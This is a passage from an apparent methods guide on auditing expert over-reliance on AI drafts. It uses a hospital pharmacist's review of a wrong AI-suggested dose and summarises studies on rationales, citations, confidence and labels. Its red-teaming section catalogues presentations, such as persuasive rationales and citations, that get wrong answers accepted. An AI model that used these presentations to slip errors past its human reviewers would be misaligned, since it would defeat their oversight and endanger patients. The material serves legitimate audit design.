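Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, sets out a protocol with much the same logic and tries it on ChatGPT. The chatbot was the checker in this trial, and the errors were in the laboratory results that it received. The protocol has seven steps:

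1. Establish the answer independently. Lavinda chose a teaching experiment that turns cyclohexene into adipic acid, and calculated that the reported 2.20 g of product was 55.5% of the possible yield.
2. Keep a verified reference case. The unaltered results served as the "known good".
3. Introduce one known change. Lavinda wrote five "known bad" versions. One raised the product to 4.80 g, or 121% of the possible yield, and another lowered its melting point by about 18 °C. A third cut the hydrogen peroxide to roughly a quarter of what the reaction needs. The others changed 2.75 mL of cyclohexene to 2.75 L and matched an infrared signal to the wrong chemical bond.
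4. Compare a neutral request with an explicit audit. Each conversation began with a request for the yield and a brief evaluation. Lavinda then wrote that a teaching assistant had said something was wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line search for anything impossible or inconsistent.
5. Recompute every quantity from the original numbers.
6. Find the point where the answer goes wrong, and quote it.
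7. Record the date and the conditions of access. Lavinda used the free ChatGPT website in July 2026, which did not identify the model behind it.

ChatGPT detected three of the five errors in its first replies. It missed the peroxide and the litres, which Lavinda had rated as hard beforehand. It found them after the remark about the teaching assistant, and the line-by-line search added nothing. There were only six conversations, one per case, and Lavinda scored them alone, knowing which case was which. Three of the five altered versions changed more than one thing. The one with the wrong melting point, for example, also described the product as "pure". The trial shows how to run the protocol but doesn't give reliable detection rates.

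In the litre case, ChatGPT reasoned validly from a false premise. It accepted the 2.75 L, worked out that the peroxide would now run out first, and reached a plausible yield of 51.2%. After the second message it recognised the unit error but kept the 51.2% instead of correcting it to 55.5%. Lavinda concludes that detecting an error and repairing it need separate scores. In the kidney probe, a pharmacist who crosses out the 33.3 but leaves the twice-daily dose has detected the error without repairing it, so the patient still gets too much of the drug.

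The remark about the teaching assistant also led ChatGPT to raise doubts about the unaltered results, though it kept the correct yield. Without the unaltered results for comparison, the remark would have seemed purely helpful. Lavinda can't tell whether the mention of an authority or the request to look again changed ChatGPT's responses.

A hint that something is wrong can change how a reviewer checks. The pharmacists who try out a probe need the hint, because the auditor wants to know whether the error can be found at all. The pharmacists being tested should get only the instructions they would have on the ward. Dong and colleagues told their raters that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its ratings, so they may have caught more errors than they would have in ordinary use.

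## Finding which presentations get a wrong answer accepted

A pharmacist who rejects the doubled enoxaparin dose in one draft might approve it in another that cites the drug's label or explains the dose persuasively. Red-teamers search for the version that gets the dose approved. They change only the presentation and keep the patient, the wrong dose and the notice that an AI wrote the draft the same. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a pharmacist's decision changed because of the presentation or because the error was easier to spot.

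The kidney probe could have these versions:

| Presentation | What the pharmacist sees |
|---|---|
| **Bare answer** | 60 mg every 12 hours, with no reason |
| **Written rationale** | The dose, the faulty calculation and a paragraph on why the full dose suits this patient |
| **Citation** | The dose and a link to the drug's label |
| **Stated confidence** | The dose and "95% confident" |
| **Disagreement between parts** | A clearance of 28.3 mL/min next to the dose for patients above 30 |
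| **Agreement with an earlier view** | The dose, introduced as confirming what the pharmacist expected |
| **Surrounding correct detail** | The dose in the middle of a long letter that is otherwise right |

Each pharmacist should see the case once, in a version chosen at random. Every presentation also needs a sound answer for comparison.

### Written rationales

A rationale could help the pharmacist notice the error, because it shows her a formula with a factor missing, but it could also persuade her that she doesn't need to check.

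In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 lay US adults, recruited online, hard factual questions and prewritten responses from a fictional model called Theta. When the responses had no sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 82.8% of those that came with one. For right answers, explanations raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2%. Explanations also lowered the share of people who said they would probably ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65.3% to 27.6%.

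In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 evaluators screen 48 real entries to a global health competition, for a total of 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Fewer than a third of the evaluators were experts, according to a UMass seminar notice that lists 72 experts and 156 community screeners.

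Adding a rationale to the recommendation didn't improve decisions any further. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI did better than the evaluators working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. The two versions therefore differ on whether the rationale cancelled the recommendation's benefit.

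The harm came mainly from recommendations to reject. Evaluators who read a rationale followed these more often, including when a panel of experts thought the entry should go forward. The overall agreement rate would not have shown this, because it was roughly 75% with or without a rationale, according to Okoone, a consultancy that summarised the later version. Okoone puts the rate at 54% among evaluators who never saw the AI's recommendation. The "right" decisions were four experts' judgements about which ideas were promising, a less certain standard than a drug label.

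Wright quotes the researchers' explanation that rationales led people to substitute "persuasive text for independent verification". A fall in the number of correct overrides is consistent with this, but it could also happen if evaluators reread the whole proposal and still found the rationale convincing.

The evidence from clinicians is less direct. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when explanations accompanied them. But those explanations were visual, and a pharmacist may respond differently to a paragraph of text.

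Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of written explanation. They gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which the participants could follow but probably not solve. Half the answers were wrong, and 25 people saw each presentation. Their published figures imply these acceptance rates:

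| Presentation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 53% | 61% |
| **Summary of the model's reasoning** | 52% | 65% |
| **Full reasoning text** | 55% | 76% |
| **Explanation in favour of the answer** | 58% | 75% |
| **Arguments for and against the answer** | 47% | 68% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest when the answer was shown alone, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% when it came with a one-sided explanation in its favour. The one-sided explanation got more wrong answers accepted, but it also got many more right ones accepted, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of those accepted. To find how often wrong doses get through, an auditor should divide the number of wrong doses accepted by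 the number shown.

The differences between presentations are also small. Each rate for wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgements, so gaps of five or six points could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues also deliberately chose people who could not check the answers, so accepting an answer was not blind trust.

### Citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports the largest effect of a citation, in an experiment with 46 doctors. Doctors whose own answer was right resisted a wrong answer from the model 92% of the time when it had no citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. Citations also helped doctors whose own answer was wrong. They adopted a correct answer 77% of the time with a citation and 34% of the time without one.

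These figures probably overstate the effect of a citation by itself. The doctors judged whether each citation supported the answer, and the researchers do not appear to have assigned support at random. A doctor already inclined to accept an answer may have read its citation generously. There were probably few cases, since the 95% confidence interval for the overall resistance rate of 64.6% runs from 51.0% to 78.4%. Some doctors may also have read the source and wrongly decided that it supported the answer, so those who accepted a wrong answer did not necessarily all do so without checking.

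Kim and colleagues found the opposite effect on wrong answers. When a response had no explanation, adding sources lowered lay people's agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so anyone who read them had a good chance of finding the mistake. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. People got 60.1% of questions right when they clicked and 49.2% when they didn't, although those who chose to click may already have been more careful.

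The effect of a citation may therefore depend on what an expert finds after opening it. In the kidney probe, a pharmacist could read the drug's label, find that the draft reports it correctly and still miss the error, which is in the calculation. Red-teamers should test citations like this separately from those that contradict the answer and those that don't exist.

### Confidence and warnings

The evidence is more direct for warnings about the whole system than for statements about one answer, such as "95% confident". In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify images of tissue as healthy or diseased. The disease, the images and the AI were all fictitious, so nobody could use medical expertise. Participants classified 60 images with the AI's suggestions, which were systematically wrong, and then 25 images alone.

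In the first experiment, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The wording that emphasised errors made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, and less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced this copying. In the third, the warning gave some protection, but people with the AI's help still made more errors than people without it.

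Earlier studies disagree on whether it matters if an AI's accuracy is described by how often it is wrong or how often it is correct. Vicente and Matute cite Lacson and colleagues (2005), who found that the wording affected how people used a diagnostic aid. They also cite Kim and Song (2020, 2023), who found that either wording made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations than no information did, but found no difference between the two. An auditor should therefore copy the warning on the hospital's screen exactly, and could test "wrong in 2% of letters" against "correct in 98%".

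Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores for individual answers brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. People still couldn't tell which answers were wrong among those with similar scores. That experiment predates chatbots, though a later trial tested colour-coded confidence signals on doctors. Neither study shows how much more often a pharmacist would approve the wrong dose if the draft added "95% confident".

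### Contradictions, agreement and correct detail

Contradictions within a wrong answer helped lay people reject it, but they still usually agreed with it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 wrong answers with explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally and in only three questions, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference.

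Kim and colleagues expected that most people could notice these contradictions, since the responses were short and needed no specialist knowledge. They warn that a contradiction may have little effect in a long or technical answer. A pharmacist should notice that a clearance of 28.3 is inconsistent with the full dose, but a lay reader who doesn't know the threshold can't.

None of these experiments tested whether experts accept an error more readily when it matches what they already think. The West Midlands case makes this plausible, since Cooke attributed the slant of the force's assessments partly to confirmation bias. To test it, an auditor could ask pharmacists, before they see the draft, whether they expect the patient to need a reduced dose. Half of those who expect the full dose would see a draft that begins "As you expected", and the other half would see the same draft without those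 words. Comparing pharmacists who expected the full dose with those who didn't would be less informative, because the first group might have prescribed it without the draft.

These experiments don't directly test the effect of surrounding correct detail either. The nearest finding is from Lane and colleagues, who link agreement with the AI to how persuasive its rationale was and how consistent it was across the judging criteria. A pharmacist who checks two correct doses in a letter might similarly assume that the third is right. An auditor could put the same wrong dose into two letters, one with three correct paragraphs and one with twelve. If pharmacists missed it more often in the longer letter, they might have trusted that letter more or run out of time. Giving both letters to unaided experts would help the auditor work out how much of the difference came from length alone.

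### The high-confidence error rate

Instead of inventing persuasive versions, red-teamers can look for wrong answers that the model itself rated as nearly certain. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, propose a measure of how often these occur. They gave three chatbots 60 anonymised cases in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict, the legal authority for it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The high-confidence error rate is:

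> wrong verdicts with a confidence score of 9 or 10 / all cases

The rates were 31.7% for Meta AI (19 cases), 15.0% for Perplexity (9 cases) and 6.7% for ChatGPT (4 cases). All three did worse on the ten cases about specific performance, where a court orders someone to carry out a contract, with accuracy between 50% and 70%. A 2018 amendment had changed the law in this area. A law firm could use the confident errors on this topic as templates for its own probes, after a lawyer verifies that each verdict was wrong. This check is especially important here because some of the cases depended on a question that the courts had not settled.

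The scores are a weak guide. The chatbots gave them only on request, so a lawyer who asks an ordinary question may never see one. The instructions also told each chatbot to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which John and colleagues accept may have raised the scores. The cut-off does little to separate misleading answers from the rest when a system is confident about nearly everything, and Meta AI's average score was 9.1. If a system always gave a 9 or 10, its high-confidence error rate would be the same as its overall error rate.

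The measure also doesn't show that anyone would accept these answers. John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students about how often they verified citations, but didn't test whether the students accepted the 32 confident errors. A model might also give a wrong answer a score of 6 but explain it so well that lawyers believe it. The firm should therefore test some less confident errors and use the lawyers' decisions to identify which ones mislead.

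### Worst-case and typical rates

Red-teamers cannot report the acceptance rate of their most successful presentation as the general rate, even for the same error. Part of that presentation's success may be luck. Suppose pharmacists would accept every version of a probe 30% of the time, and the team tries 20 versions, collecting ten independent responses to each. The chance that at least one version gets six or more acceptances is still about 62%. The team should test the winning version again on pharmacists who took no part in the search.

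Even an accurate worst-case rate isn't the typical one, because most wrong answers on the ward may look different. Suppose pharmacists accept a wrong dose 20% of the time when it comes bare, 30% with a rationale and 60% with a rationale and a citation. If 70% of the hospital's faulty drafts are bare, 25% have a rationale and 5% have both, the typical rate is:

> 0.70 × 20% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.05 × 60% = 24.5%

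The worst-case rate is more than twice as high. The weights must come from faulty drafts because the model may cite sources more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

The choice of questions can distort a rate in the same way. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly. When the answers came without an explanation or sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the questions. The 78.2% agreement with wrong answers is therefore a poor estimate of how often lay people believe a chatbot's mistakes, and an even poorer estimate of how often pharmacists do.

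The worst-case rate is still useful to the hospital because the mix of presentations can change. If an update made the model add a rationale and a citation to every draft, the typical rate in this example would rise from 24.5% to 60%, even if the pharmacists and the errors stayed the same.

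## Choosing comparisons that separate trust from other causes

Suppose 100 pharmacists review the draft with the doubled enoxaparin dose, and 40 approve it. The auditor can't yet attribute these approvals to trust in the model. Some of the 40 may have given up their own view because of the draft. But some may have thought from the start that the woman needed the full dose, and others may not have known that weak kidneys call for a lower one. Some might also have approved the same draft from a colleague. The auditor needs a different comparison to rule out each of these other explanations.

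### Recording the expert's own answer first

In a two-stage design, the pharmacist reads the patient's record and writes down a dose, then sees the draft and makes a final decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, uses this design and also collects a confidence rating at both stages. If the pharmacist first writes 60 mg once a day and then approves the twice-daily dose, the draft changed her mind, but if she first wrote the twice-daily dose herself, she already believed it. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep their own correct answer despite wrong advice.

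*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The questions were meant to be hard for non-specialists. Participants gave a guess and a probability, questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and could then revise their answer. The model's own answers, collected beforehand, were right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

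Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so on average people would have done better by copying it every time. The researchers also used the first answers to measure how far people moved towards the model. With the average shift, someone who began 50% sure of the model's answer would have ended up about 82% sure when it was right and about 69% sure when it was wrong. People therefore moved towards wrong answers too, though less far. The half of participants who had first read the model's arguments for both options did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall.

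People gave the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's earlier answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. If experts question a live model, it may therefore not repeat the error being tested, so showing everyone the same stored draft is safer. In another 40 of the 72, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Questioning the same model can therefore expose an error, even if it is a weak check.

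In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. They were not blindly trusting the model, since they had looked for evidence.

The main drawback of a two-stage design is that answering first can itself reduce over-reliance. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier research in which people were less likely to follow wrong AI advice once they had made a decision. Its own participants did not show this benefit when the AI's explanation directly countered the choice they had just made.

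In the kidney probe, answering first could matter even more, because a pharmacist who works out the dose has already done the calculation that the draft gets wrong. The auditor would learn whether she gives up a right answer, but not whether she would have checked the draft on the ward, where she sees it before working out the dose herself. To measure the effect of answering first, the auditor can show half the pharmacists the draft straight away. If 40% of them accept the wrong dose, compared with 20% of those who answered first, the 40% is the better estimate for the ward.

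### Experts working without the model

The auditor can also give a random half of the pharmacists the case without any draft. Unlike the panel that tried out the probe, these pharmacists are asked only to choose a dose, not to look for an error. If 15 out of 100 choose the doubled dose, compared with 40 out of 100 who see the wrong draft, the draft accounts for about 25 of the 40. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 13 to 37 percentage points.

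Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, show why a high acceptance rate needs this comparison. In their first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory solved seven puzzles, each with an obvious wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. Of these people, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with the puzzles assigned at random. Both right and wrong answers came with a short rationale.

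People who consulted the chatbot followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. But people working alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

A wrong answer from the chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles, including those for which people never opened the chat. People opened the chat for 52.8% of the puzzles for which the chatbot's answer was wrong. If the chatbot affected only people who opened the chat, their accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). By this rough estimate, people would otherwise have answered correctly in about a third of the cases in which they followed the wrong answer.

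These findings come from laboratory and online volunteers solving puzzles, not professionals working in their own field. Wharton Executive Education (2026), writing about its own business school's research, still presents them as significant for anyone who manages people.

Adding an unaided group doubles the number of experts needed, and the comparison gives only an average, so the auditor can't tell which of the 40 pharmacists the draft misled. In their later experiments, Shaw and Nave avoided the need for a second group by giving everyone the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle. A hospital could similarly remove the draft from one case in ten, provided that different pharmacists lose it on different cases.

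The same comparison can also show that experts rely on AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. An auditor who assumed that experts trust AI too much could have recommended the wrong training.

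### A group that sees only sound answers

A pharmacist with a draft also has a different task from one without, because she has to read several paragraphs and use an approval form. She may misread the interval or run out of time. The auditor can measure these mistakes by giving another group the same cases with only correct drafts. If 5 out of 100 of these pharmacists still end up with the wrong dose, something other than a planted error caused their mistakes.

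This group also shows how pharmacists behave when they have no reason to become suspicious. If they change correct doses in 2% of drafts, while pharmacists who see both wrong and sound drafts do so in 8%, seeing errors has probably made the second group more cautious about all drafts.

But a group given sound drafts can't replace an unaided group. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points compared with working alone, and right answers raised it by 25.2. An auditor who compared only wrong and sound drafts would see a gap of 39.5 points and could easily mistake all of it for harm.

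### The same error from a colleague

To find out whether the pharmacists defer to the AI or to any draft, the auditor can tell half of them that a colleague wrote the draft. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 Greek school teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, which was attributed to a colleague or an AI grader depending on the teacher's group. The teacher then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

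The mark of 5 was wrong in both versions. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 points in either version.

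| | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Too harsh** | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| **Too lenient** | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Goulas and colleagues report that the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger under the AI label. This figure comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers and puts the effect at 0.30 points. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks the difference could easily be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.63 to 0.41, so the label could have had as large an effect there as on harsh marks.

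Most of the error remained when teachers believed the suggested mark came from a colleague. Without the colleague label, an auditor might have attributed all 1.59 points to trust in AI, when the AI label accounts for only 0.2 to 0.3. The source of the rest is unclear because every teacher saw a suggested mark. A group marking the exercise without one would have shown how much of the error came from seeing a suggestion.

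The researchers attribute most of the label's effect to a belief that the AI was competent. But teachers rated the grader's competence only after giving their marks, and the paper's account of those ratings is inconsistent. It reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI for both harsh and lenient marks, but explains the harsh result by saying that the AI label raised perceived ability.

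Labeling a draft as human-written has its own drawbacks. Experts may be reluctant to correct a colleague, or may enjoy it, so the comparison isn't neutral. The error also has to be one that both a person and a model could plausibly make. Goulas and colleagues had a focus group construct plausible human mistakes, then compared them with marking errors from ChatGPT. The auditor must also mislead some of the experts about who wrote the draft and tell them afterwards.

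A familiar tool is sometimes a better comparison for AI than a colleague is. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care doctors to make decisions about written cases of urinary tract infection. The doctors decided once before and once after receiving a diagnostic result. The researchers presented the result either as an AI prediction or as an equally accurate dipstick test, a common urine test. With this design, they could compare how much doctors changed their decisions under each label.

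Results from one task may not apply to another. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), which involved more than 1,100 online workers, reports that a key factor in how receptive people are to advice is whether they already believe its source suits the task. For example, pharmacists might defer to an AI on arithmetic but not on whether a frail patient can manage injections at home.

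### Optional access and the option to decline

The test should offer the model the same way the workplace does, because people who choose to consult a model differ from those who don't. A discharge draft appears whether or not the doctor wants it, but a solicitor may choose when to open a chatbot. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with more trust in AI opened the chat more often. When a wrong answer was available, people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of puzzles and followed it in 79.8% of those cases, or about 42% of the time overall. An auditor testing an optional tool should report how often people follow wrong answers both when they consult it and across all cases.

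The expert should also be able to decline to decide. If the only choices are to approve the draft or change it, a pharmacist who would have phoned the kidney specialist has to guess, and the auditor may count the guess as trust.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants, most or all of them recruited online and none chosen for expertise. Everyone answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model would probably get wrong, and the one they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did. In the first four experiments people could ask for its answer, while in the last one it appeared automatically. These are the shares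 of questions that people declined when no money depended on their answers:

| Experiment | Participants | Access to the model's answer | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1a** | 314 | On request | 36% | 6% |
| **1b** | 310 | On request | 44% | 3% |
| **2** | 812 | On request | 17% | 1% |
| **3** | 843 | On request | 32% | 2% |
| **4** | 853 | Automatic | 35% | 1% |

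The participant numbers for experiments 2 to 4 include groups paid for accuracy. Among unpaid participants, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must therefore have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed, and not just used the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Displaying answers automatically made little difference to refusals, probably because people in experiment 3 already requested the answer to about five of the six questions. But this compares separate experiments, and people were not randomly assigned to optional or automatic advice.

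These results don't establish blind trust, because people who have forgotten a film have some reason to accept an answer from a tool they expect to be right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether refusals fall as sharply when the advice is usually right. They also did not record whether participants looked anything up.

In a hospital test, the option could be a button that refers the draft letter to a senior pharmacist. A pharmacist could then avoid every error by referring every draft, so the auditor should also count how many sound drafts she refers.

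Experiment 2 was the only one that asked people to rate their confidence after each question, and people without AI declined to answer only 17% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the rating encouraged people to guess. In the next experiment, which dropped the rating, people without AI declined 32% of the time. An auditor who adds a confidence rating to a form that normally has none may similarly change how often experts refer a case.

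### Earlier cases and their order

If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, a pharmacist sees an average of 49 sound drafts before the first bad one. A short test, with 20 drafts for example, can't make errors that rare, which limits what it can show. But the auditor can vary when the first error appears. Half the pharmacists could see it after two sound drafts and half after 15. If the second group misses it more often, the run of sound drafts may have made them less careful, or they may be tired. To help separate these explanations, a third group could review 15 letters written by people before seeing the first wrong draft.

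A test can also be split into two phases, one that gives people experience with the AI and one that measures the effect of that experience. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people completed six tasks with an AI that either gave advice on every task or withheld it on two. The researchers then measured how readily each group accepted advice on two further tasks.

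Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used two phases in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* to test whether errors on easy tasks reduce later reliance more than errors on hard ones. They recruited 577 US adults online, not experts, and showed them ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. Each participant saw one, three or five of these attempts fail, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

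In the second phase, participants bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The computer then picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, so someone who expects to succeed half the time would do best to bid $0.25.

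The average bid fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The bids changed less than the tool's success rate did. If people bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth, they expected to succeed 54% of the time after seeing the tool succeed nine times in ten, and 42% after seeing five successes in ten. Part of the reason may be that participants had to write the requests themselves and doubted their own skill.

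The result suggests that the number of errors people see early in a test affects their later reliance, though there is no clear evidence that the errors' difficulty does. But Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to use a tool. Someone who pays to use it might still check every diagram, so the bids don't measure how readily people accept a wrong answer.

A pharmacist who finds one planted error will probably search the next draft harder. Goulas and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each teacher a single case, but then needed over a thousand teachers. A hospital with 30 pharmacists has to test each one more than once. It can vary the order so that each wrong draft comes early for some pharmacists and late for others, and separately report the share of pharmacists who catch the first wrong draft they see. That share is the least affected by suspicion, although it is based on only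 one decision per pharmacist.

### What participants know and what they gain

The auditor should give no feedback until the test is over, because feedback may change how often people reject wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people online, one group earned money for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. That group rejected 42.3% of the model's wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the other group. Since the same people got both the money and the feedback, we can't tell which made the difference.

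Marcoccia and colleagues tested financial incentives without feedback. Participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, the incentives doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14% and raised refusals from 1% to 7%, but both figures were still far below those of people without AI. Recchia and colleagues found no significant effect from telling half their participants about a £6 bonus. However, that bonus rewarded right answers less directly, since it depended on whether GPT-3.5 answered other questions better when it imitated the participants' way of questioning it.

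These results give the hospital a reason not to offer prizes for catching errors in the test unless the ward also offers them in normal work. The auditor can truthfully call the test a study of how staff review letters, so that the pharmacists don't check more carefully than usual, and explain the planted errors afterwards. All the pharmacists should take the test within a few days of each other, before the first ones tell the others what to look for.

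### Matching the design to the question

Of the experiments by Goulas, Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia, and Anthis, only the one with teachers used experts in their own field, so it is the best evidence on how professionals respond to an AI label. The others are mainly useful as examples of how to design a test.

None of these comparisons shows whether an expert checked the model's answer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An auditor who looked only at the final answers could miss both tendencies. An audit of blind trust therefore also needs a record of what each expert opened, calculated or looked up. The table gives the smallest design that could answer each question, assuming the auditor has already verified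 the reference answers and tried out the probes.

| Audit question | Minimum design |
|---|---|
| **Do experts catch enough wrong drafts in their usual way of working?** | Wrong and sound drafts in random order, shown as they are at work |
| **Did the expert check the draft?** | The same test, with a record of the sources opened and calculations made |
| **Does the draft make experts abandon a right answer?** | Two-stage design, plus a group that sees the draft straight away |
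| **Does a wrong draft cause errors that experts would not make alone?** | Random assignment to a wrong draft or no draft |
| **Do errors come from the draft's content or from the review process?** | Random assignment to a wrong or a sound draft of the same case |
| **Do experts defer to AI more than to a colleague?** | The same wrong draft, randomly labelled as the work of an AI or a colleague |
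| **How much harm does an optional chatbot do?** | Random assignment to access or no access, with results for all cases and for consulted cases |
| **Does the model stop experts from referring cases they are unsure about?** | An option to refer, with and without the model |
| **Do experts become less careful after a run of sound drafts?** | A first error at a random position, plus a group that does the same amount of earlier work without AI |

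## Scoring acceptance of right and wrong answers

In a two-stage test, the auditor compares three answers with the reference answer for each decision: the expert's first answer, the model's answer and the expert's final answer. Auditors can combine these into a dozen measures, and the same experts can look careful on some and gullible on others.

Suppose pharmacists make 400 decisions, each between a full and a reduced dose. These are invented results:

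| Model's dose | Pharmacist's first dose | Decisions | Final dose right | Final dose wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | Right | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| **Wrong** | Wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| **Right** | Wrong | 90 | 63 | 27 |
| **Right** | Right | 210 | 210 | 0 |

With only two doses to choose from, a pharmacist who disagrees with a wrong model must be right. Nobody leaves an answer that the model shares, so all the changes of mind come from the 150 decisions in which the pharmacist and the model first disagreed. The usual measures are:

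| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | Final answers that match the model's / all decisions | 337/400 = 84.25% |
| **Acceptance of wrong answers** | Wrong answers accepted / wrong answers shown | 64/100 = 64% |
| **Catch rate** | Wrong answers rejected / wrong answers shown | 36/100 = 36% |
| **Rejection of right answers** | Right answers rejected / right answers shown | 27/300 = 9% |
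| **Switch fraction** | Switches to the model's answer / first disagreements | 87/150 = 58% |
| **Relative self-reliance** | Right first answers kept / right first answers that the model contradicted | 36/60 = 0.60 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | Wrong first answers corrected / wrong first answers that the model contradicted | 63/90 = 0.70 |
| **Accuracy after disagreement** | Right final answers after a first disagreement / first disagreements | 99/150 = 66% |
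| **Accuracy before advice** | Right first answers / all decisions | 270/400 = 67.5% |
| **Accuracy after advice** | Right final answers / all decisions | 309/400 = 77.25% |
| **Accuracy of the model alone** | Right model answers / all decisions | 300/400 = 75% |

The pharmacists agreed with the model 337 times, but in 250 of those cases they had chosen the same dose before seeing the model's. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two relative measures to separate this overlap from real changes of mind. Both measures count only decisions in which the expert's first answer differed from the model's and one of the two was right.

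None of these scores replaces a log of the sources a pharmacist opened and the text she edited.

### Changed minds and better decisions

The 64% acceptance rate matters to the hospital because all 64 wrong doses could reach patients. But it overstates how often the model's answer persuaded anyone. In 40 of the 64 cases, the pharmacist had already chosen the wrong dose. Pharmacists gave up the right dose in only 24 cases, which is 40% of the 60 in which they had first chosen it.

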